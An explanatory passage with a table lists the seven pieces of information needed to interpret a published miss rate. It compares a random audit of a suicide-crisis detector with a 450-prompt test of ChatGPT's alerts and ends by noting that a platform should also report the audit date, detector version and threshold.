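A reader needs seven pieces of information to interpret a published miss rate. The table compares a random audit of the running example with the 450-prompt test of ChatGPT's alerts.

| Item | Audit of the running example | The 450-prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | About 199 missed crises, estimated from 4 in the sample | Unknown; the test gives only the 2 alerts received |
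| Denominator | About 999 crises, of which the detector found 800 | Unknown; 251 prompts warranted a crisis resource, not necessarily an alert |
| Unit | Conversations | Prompts for the tests, but conversations or longer periods for the alerts |
| Definition | Current suicidal thoughts, with or without a plan | Psychiatrists' judgment for the prompts, OpenAI's unpublished criteria for the alerts |
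| Sampling method | 20,000 drawn at random from 994,205 unflagged conversations | Prompts written to imitate teenagers |
| Labeler error | Reviewers recognize at least 60% of crises | Not measured |
| 95% interval for the miss rate | 6% to 51% | Cannot be calculated |

Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments* page describes its method as simulating how young people use AI, and the organization did not set out to estimate a miss rate. The missing information matters only when readers treat two alerts in 450 prompts as a miss rate.

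A platform should also report when the audit took place and which detector version and threshold it used, since a change in any of these can change the result.
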